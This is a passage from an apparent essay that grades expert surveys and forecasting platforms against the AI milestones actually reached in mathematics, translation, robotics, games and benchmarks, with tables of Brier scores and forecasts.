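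The other mathematics task was to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals", and to come up with the theorems. This also got a 5% chance, with a median date of 2066.

By August 2026, AI agents had answered more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified, according to Planned Obsolescence. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, as Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff note in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026).

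The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes two of OpenAI's proofs in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). One proves the Unique Games Conjecture and has a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly does not exist. Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The other shows that L = BPL, meaning that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

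More followed in November, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI. OpenAI also released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) covers a paper by Khanna, Putterman and Song, who gave a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

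The best of these results are well above the level the survey asked for, and there are enough results to call the work routine. It is less clear that AI can come up with the theorems itself, because people had posed the famous problems it solved. Several people replying to an August X post by the Planned Obsolescence author about AI's mathematical results also said that AI agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper alone. That matters less here because the survey asked for proofs, not papers. The task is disputed but counts as met, because a program that settles questions experts had worked on for years can very probably also state a new theorem worth publishing.

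### Translation and transcription

The translation task set a fairly low standard, that of a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". It covered most types of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Levermore judged it not met in February 2023. At WMT, the field's annual contest, judges have rated the best systems about as highly as professional translators for some major language pairs. A system that close to professional level should beat an untrained bilingual person on most texts, even if it still does badly on poetry, so this milestone is met.

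The transcription milestone was to match a typical human's accuracy on accented speech in a noisy place. In a 2024 experiment, the phoneticians Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff played noisy recordings of English to native listeners and to speech recognition programs. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 did better than the listeners in every condition except realistic pub noise, where it did about as well. The experiment tested noise more thoroughly than accents. But human listeners also have trouble with unfamiliar accents, and the comparison is with a typical person, not a professional, so this milestone is met too.

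### Songs and novels

The program had to produce a complete recording of a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40". In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated country song, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country downloads. A few thousand sales can top that chart, so this is far from a Top 40 hit. But a place in the Top 40 also depends on promotion and the singer's fame, while the survey's criterion was only that the song be good enough. Whether the task has been met is disputed, and it counts as not met because there is no confirmed Top 40 hit that a program made by itself.

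The milestone of writing a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New York Times ..." has not been met. Its ten-year probability was 1%, the lowest of all 32 milestones. As before, a work could be good enough without selling well, but here there is less evidence of quality. In August 2026 the Planned Obsolescence post's author still called AI agents' writing poor. Two AI models used to help grade the post's predictions both judged that AI clearly could not yet write a text adventure game with ten hours of play as good as an admired human one. A bestselling novel also has to hold a reader's interest for hours.

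### Robots

A laboratory demonstration usually shows that a robot can do something at least once, in conditions its makers chose. The survey's robot tasks required more, such as folding laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".

Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* describes the closest result so far. A robot from the French company Gobano worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, succeeding 99.5% of the time at 68% of a human worker's pace. It folded only white towels, all similar in shape. In 2025 another robot, Dyna-1, folded more than 700 napkins in 24 hours at 60% of human speed, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). That is about one napkin every two minutes, which implies that a human would take over a minute per napkin, a slow pace unless the fold was elaborate.

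Clothes are harder to fold because they vary more. Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026) reports that the company XYZ halved its robot's folding time to about 25 seconds, with a 96% success rate. According to *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, a model from the company Generalist folded 86 T-shirts in a row, and another developer's model has folded varied items in a home it had not seen before. Generalist's own announcement, *GEN-1*, reports success rates above 99% on several simple tasks.

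These robots have become reliable, and some can handle unfamiliar clothes, but none has shown a shop worker's speed across a shop's range of clothing. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. They do not consider speed the main obstacle to using robots, since a machine can work 20 hours a day or while its owner is out. The survey's laundry milestone explicitly includes speed, however, so it has not been met.

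The Lego milestone was to assemble "any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions" using ordinary robot hardware, and it has not been met. In *The Robots Build Now, Too*, Generalist describes a robot that watches a person build a small Lego structure and then copies it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Unleashing Creativity with AI and Robots* describes a two-armed robot that builds structures from interlocking bricks by itself. Both robots have the precision needed to press bricks together, but neither is shown following a printed booklet through hundreds of steps or handling the wheels, gears and hinges in many sets. Robots that assemble flat-pack furniture, which also combines varied parts with many steps, are at an "early research stage" according to Rivière and Denain.

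The remaining robot task was to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets" with a two-legged robot. *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a robot from the phone maker Honor won the Beijing half-marathon for robots on 19 April 2026. It steered itself and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, compared with the human record of about 57 minutes. It averaged 11 minutes and 57 seconds per 5 kilometres, and the men's road record for that distance is 12 minutes and 49 seconds.

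The milestone is met, because a robot that can keep up this pace for 21 kilometres could surely do so for 5. The course had corners, slopes and uneven ground, though the race allowed battery swaps that took about 10 seconds, according to SA Instrumentation & Control's *Humanoid robots are moving faster* (2026). The robot did not race the record holders in person, and other robots fell over or hit a barrier. The year before, the winning robot had taken 2 hours and 40 minutes.

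### Games

The games sample includes four tasks. Atari counts as met because of Agent57's results, but this is disputed because "all Atari games" could include games outside the usual benchmark. StarCraft and Angry Birds are also disputed, but count as not met. No program has publicly beaten the best players of either game under the survey's conditions, though a leading lab that spent a year on either one might well succeed. The Go task, which is to beat the best players after playing only as many games as they have, is not met. Because the task limits the number of games, labs could not use their usual remedy of more practice.

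### Scores for the sample

The dates in the table are medians from the respondents who answered the fixed-probability form of the question. The combined curves of Grace and colleagues give somewhat different dates, such as 2059 for publishable theorems.

| Task | 50% date | Chance by mid-2026 | Verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 5% | Met | 0.90 |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 5% | Disputed, counted as met | 0.90 |
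| Translation | 2023 | 50% | Met | 0.25 |
| Transcription | 2026 | 65% | Met | 0.12 |
| Top 40 song | 2026 | 27.5% | Disputed, counted as not met | 0.08 |
| Bestselling novel | 2046 | 1% | Not met | 0.00 |
| Laundry | 2021 | 55% | Not met | 0.30 |
| 5 km race | 2026 | 30% | Met | 0.49 |
| Lego | 2026 | 57.5% | Not met | 0.33 |
| StarCraft II | 2021 | 70% | Disputed, counted as not met | 0.49 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 90% | Disputed, counted as not met | 0.81 |
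| All Atari games | 2026 | 50% | Disputed, counted as met | 0.25 |
| Go with few games | 2024 | 10% | Not met | 0.01 |

The squared errors add up to 4.94, which gives a Brier score of 0.38. This is much worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would give. Reversing all five disputed verdicts improves the score to 0.25. The combination of disputed verdicts that most favours the experts gives 0.22, and the least favourable gives 0.41.

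The two mathematics tasks and Angry Birds account for 53% of the total error. Without them the score is 0.23, so the experts did only slightly better than coin-flipping on the other ten tasks. The undisputed "not met" verdicts for laundry and Lego affect the score less, because the experts gave both tasks a probability close to 50%. If robots do both by mid-2027, the score will improve by only 0.02.

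The respondents who gave dates did worse, scoring 0.44, mainly because they were far more confident about laundry, StarCraft and Go. This score uses probabilities for the ten-year mark estimated by drawing straight lines between their 10%, 50% and 90% dates, with 10% or 90% used for tasks outside that range. The difference is some evidence for the fixed-year form, but 13 tasks are too few to settle which form is better.

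### Errors by field

The experts were most wrong about mathematics, where they expected AI to progress far more slowly than it did. People kept underestimating AI's progress in mathematics until very recently. In January 2026, the Planned Obsolescence post gave AI only about a 20% chance of writing, by the end of the year, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, its author called the outcome ambiguous but thought AI had reached that level in spirit.

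The experts were too optimistic about robots folding and assembling objects, and too cautious about robots running. Running depends mainly on a robot's own body, which its designers know in detail, while folding and assembly depend on objects that bend, slip or vary. ScienceBlog, summarising an annual survey of AI, reports that robots succeeded at about 12% of real household tasks while AI models matched or exceeded people in competition mathematics.

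Robotics demonstrations can still arrive earlier than expected. A roboticist named Holson set 15 household challenges, such as spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key, and expected robots to need years. Within months, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American. But Rivière and Denain put its average success rate on these challenges at around 52%. These results would justify a "yes" to a survey question about whether a robot could ever do such a task, but not to one about whether it could do the task as well as a person.

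The experts seem to have judged many tasks by how hard they are for people. They gave at most a 5% chance to proving new theorems, winning the Putnam and writing a bestseller, which very few people can do. They gave more than 50% to folding clothes, building with Lego and playing Angry Birds, which many children can do. Popular Science attributes the slow progress of laundry robots to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Novels are an exception, since they are hard for people and, so far, for machines too. AI gets far more feedback to learn from on formal proofs, which a program can check, than on novels, which readers have to judge.

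The verdicts on the game predictions depend on what labs chose to work on. The experts gave high probabilities to AI mastering StarCraft and Angry Birds, and they may have been right that labs could do it, but the leading labs had little reason to demonstrate it after 2019.

### Does the 2023 picture still hold?

In 2023 the experts' total looked accurate, but their dates for individual tasks were little better than a constant guess. They were still roughly right about the overall pace after ten years, or somewhat too cautious. Their ten-year probabilities for all 32 tasks add up to 12.9, while the answers in the fixed-probability form imply about 18. Levermore had counted ten tasks as met by 2023, and the sample adds five: the Putnam, theorems, translation, the race and Atari. That makes 15, but ten other tasks have not been graded since 2023, including the history essay, which AI has very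 likely mastered. The true total is therefore probably above 12.9 and could be close to 18.

The individual predictions have held up less well. Levermore's 2023 verdicts and rounding rule give the same 13 tasks a score of 0.13, because most had low probabilities and had not happened. Five more now count as met, including both mathematics tasks, and the score is three times as high. The comparison is rough, since Levermore used the fixed-probability answers, but the 2023 score was clearly low largely because it was too early for some of the tasks to have been met.

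The disputed verdicts determine whether the experts ranked the tasks in the right order. Under the provisional verdicts, the experts had given an average chance of 34% to the tasks that AI went on to do and 44% to those it did not. Reversing the disputed verdicts changes the averages to 48% and 30%. StarCraft and Angry Birds account for most of that change, so a public attempt at those two games by a leading lab would do more to settle the question than further argument about the wording.

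## Do other forecasters predict milestones better than AI researchers?

The researchers who answered the 2016 and 2022 surveys knew machine learning but had no particular training in forecasting, and many seem to have guessed. The obvious alternatives are forecasting platforms, trained forecasters, individuals who publish and grade their own predictions, and extrapolation of trends. Some of these have done better, mostly on short-term questions about benchmarks. But hardly anyone has tested them all on the same questions, so most of the scores below can't be compared directly.

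### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people give probabilities for future events and receive scores for accuracy. It combines their forecasts in two ways. The community prediction is the median of users' forecasts, weighted towards recent ones. The Metaculus prediction also gives more weight to users with good records, and moves the result towards 0% or 100% to compensate for common biases.

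*Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) compares both with a simple baseline, Laplace's rule of succession. If s of the n earlier questions in the same categories ended in "yes", the rule gives the next question a (s + 1)/(n + 2) probability of "yes". For example, after three yeses in eight questions, it gives 40%. The table shows Brier scores averaged over each question's lifetime, where lower is better.

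| Forecast | AI questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| Community prediction | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.160 | 0.122 |
| Gain of the Metaculus prediction over the rule | 0.088 | 0.125 |

Alexander gives these gains as 0.88 and 1.25, but Brier scores only run from 0 to 1, so he must have misplaced the decimal point. He also describes the gain on AI as about half the overall gain. It is 70% of the overall gain for the Metaculus prediction and 32% for the community prediction.

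The comparison shows that Metaculus users knew something about AI, but not that AI is harder to predict than other subjects. The AI questions may have had more uncertain outcomes, as Metaculus points out in an analysis of its own record. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a score worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%. If a platform's AI questions are near even odds and its politics questions are about unlikely events, its users will score worse on AI even if they are equally skilled at both.

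The baseline is also weak. About 34% of all the questions ended in "yes", so someone who knew that rate and always answered 34% would have scored 0.22. The question sets differ slightly because Grilo left out questions that belong to groups. The baseline covers 56 AI questions among 1,372, while the Metaculus scores cover 64 among 1,735.

Metaculus's own analysis found that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 on AI questions and the Metaculus prediction had 0.182. The analysis also covered 88 questions about quantities, such as a date or a benchmark score. For these, it averaged the Brier scores of every possible question of the form "will the value be below x?". The community scored 0.096, while spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would score 0.172.

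For a comparison with the researchers, how far ahead people were forecasting matters more. The community prediction on AI questions had an average score of 0.240 six months before they resolved and 0.254 a year before, which is no better than always answering 50%. The Metaculus prediction did far better, scoring 0.119 and 0.107, but only 21 questions were open six months before resolving and only 13 a year before. Levermore's first grading gave the 2016 survey 0.19 for forecasts made more than six years ahead, so the researchers did not clearly do worse than the crowd.

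### Steinhardt's contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any system would have reached on four benchmarks by each June from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests video recognition. The fourth benchmark measures how well a system classifies small images that an attacker has altered to fool it.

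| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The MATH miss was so large partly because the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, came out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the record at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters had also expected a score of only 52% by 2025, so they were about three years off either way.

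Low effort does not explain this. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, around $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. A model scored 50.3% in 2022, which was near the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports results of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar but slightly more accurate. Hypermind's July 2022 median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, again far too low.

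He listed possible sources of improvement and added up what each might contribute. For MATH, he could easily imagine a 14-point gain from better prompting, more training data of the right kind and better ways of combining answers. The actual gain was about 18 points. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data as well, and some of the improvements he listed did not contribute.

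Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, followed by the AI experts in a 2022 tournament, the superforecasters in the same tournament (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts), and Hypermind last. The ranking is tentative because he was grading himself on two benchmarks. The tournament asked about 2024, not 2023, so he also had to use Metaculus's latest forecast in place of the actual outcome.

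### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The institute later graded the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

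| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups predicted slower progress than actually occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by much more. The four outcomes all depended on better language models, so the forecasting errors should not be counted as four independent failures.

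Part of the gap may come from who knew about recent results. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH accuracy in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva reached in mid-2022. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva before their first forecasts were due. Respondents to the 2022 researcher survey had a similar problem with the poker and Python milestones.

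Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were nearly equally accurate, because the experts' advantage in AI was offset by worse forecasts on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only in AI. Their better AI forecasts may therefore owe as much to optimism about their own field as to knowledge of it.

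Combining participants' forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between groups of forecasters. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, while the best group was only 0.18 standard deviations more accurate than the worst.

### Extrapolation and Brundage's graded forecasts

Individuals in the tournament failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. This counts less against them because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly, and a prediction of no change is hard to beat on those. The no-change rule would have done very badly on MATH.

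Extrapolation has worked best for AI measures that already had a history of results. Yamashita's forecast for Go was an early example, and Brundage's for Atari was another. In May 2016 Brundage drew lines through past scores and predicted that the best median score on Atari would be 190% to 250% of the human tester's by the end of the year. Two DeepMind papers that autumn reported scores, one near the bottom of that range and one near the top. Brundage judged his 2016 forecasts "decent and reasonably well-calibrated" but warned that he might be biased. He didn't calculate a Brier score because he had given few probabilities.

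For 2017 he attached a confidence level to every forecast, and in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) he reported a score of 0.22, slightly better than chance. He did best where he knew the area or could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few bullish experts or on a sense that a field was "hot".

That score is better than it looks. Most of the dozen forecasts he had listed for 2017 carried confidence levels of 60% or 70%. Perfect calibration at those levels would have earned him about 0.20 on average. He scored poorly mainly because he was unsure, and his level of uncertainty was about right.

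A trend line can't predict a result that has no earlier data to extrapolate from, such as the proof of a particular theorem. It also fails when the trend changes, as it did for AI companies' revenue in 2025.

### Graded forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Half of the participants in Dean and Lifland's survey for the end of 2025 expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, decades earlier than the researchers in Grace's surveys did. Epoch AI compared the participants' median forecasts with the results.

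| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
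| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This is the best record on benchmarks of any large group here. However, it covers only one year, and OpenAI's o3 had already raised the top scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified before the survey closed. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

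The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling even the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

Forecasts for 2026 have fallen behind much faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its regular panel's predictions for the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. If this measure doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for its 50% time horizon, it will be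 near 14 hours by the end of December.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, came third in the 2025 survey. She made forecasts for software engineering on 14 January 2026, and within weeks they felt "much too conservative" to her (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). A forecaster can also err in one direction and then the other. In 2025 ryan_greenblatt moved his expectations later because progress had not been unusually fast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later reported that two successive rounds of new models had been better than its author expected.

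The panel's largest miss so far is in mathematics. In August and September 2025, it estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The experts' median estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

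On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also reports that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September.

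Some panellists had given low forecasts because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, has not decided whether to give it for this proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Those panellists may be right about the prize, but the proof itself appeared in little more than a year.

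Metaculus users were closer on one version of the question. In late 2025, they put the chance at 38% on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). This is an easier question because it sets no near deadline. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, TheZvi quotes Yudkowsky as noting that a week before the proof, forecasters still predicted 2035 for the hypothesis. He may have meant Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which shows a median of December 2035. But only 17 people had answered it, and it requires that the AI work independently and that the solution be published in a journal. Alpöge guided Claude towards the approach that worked, so his proof probably doesn't meet those terms.

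### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks and mathematics. Of the nine median benchmark forecasts from Steinhardt's first year and the 2025 survey, seven were too low, although three of those were very close. The two that were not too low were for altered images and SWE-bench Verified. The tournament and the 2026 panel also underestimated progress, by wider margins.

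There is much less evidence that forecasters expect real-world effects too early. They overestimated public concern about technology in 2025, but underestimated revenue, a direct measure of how much people use AI, by nearly half. They also underestimated one measure of danger. The median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", and it did.

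None of these contests has graded a forecast about robots. The main evidence on robots is still the 2016 survey, whose respondents expected them to master laundry and Lego too early and running too late. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* expects driverless cars to spread more slowly than the average expert does. He argues that AI gains capabilities quickly but comes into use slowly, in this case because each city brings new regulations. The argument is plausible, but his forecast is for 2027 and has not yet been tested.

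### Who chooses the questions?

All these records depend on what the organisers chose to ask. People write questions about benchmarks that are new, far from solved and in the news, and laboratories are about to work on the same ones. Such questions will make forecasters seem to underestimate progress even if they are right about AI as a whole. Someone who picks their own questions can also improve their score by including safe ones. Brundage's list for 2017 included a 95% forecast that nobody would build human-level AI that year.

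It is best to compare forecasters only on identical questions, because a hard or lopsided list then affects everyone. On that basis, AI experts beat superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, and the Metaculus crowd probably beat both. Using identical questions removes differences in difficulty, but the choice of questions can still favour one group. If organisers mostly ask about technologies that turn out to move fast, the forecasters who expect the most change will win, as the reversed result on climate technology shows.

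A stronger remedy is to take the choice of questions away from people. ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects, generates some of its questions from public data with fixed templates and takes others from existing forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on the template questions in May 2026 and that one has since passed them on the platform questions. These are general questions about the world, so the result does not show that AI systems can predict AI milestones. However, AI systems could answer every question on a long list, which no panel of experts has time to do.

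The surveyed researchers can't be compared fairly with the other groups. The closest comparison is from the summer of 2022, when the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to equal the best Putnam contestants by 2027. DeepSeek's model did so in November 2025. Also in the summer of 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by mid-2025 in a contest of similar difficulty. The dates and contests differ, but the researchers were probably closer than the superforecasters on competition mathematics.
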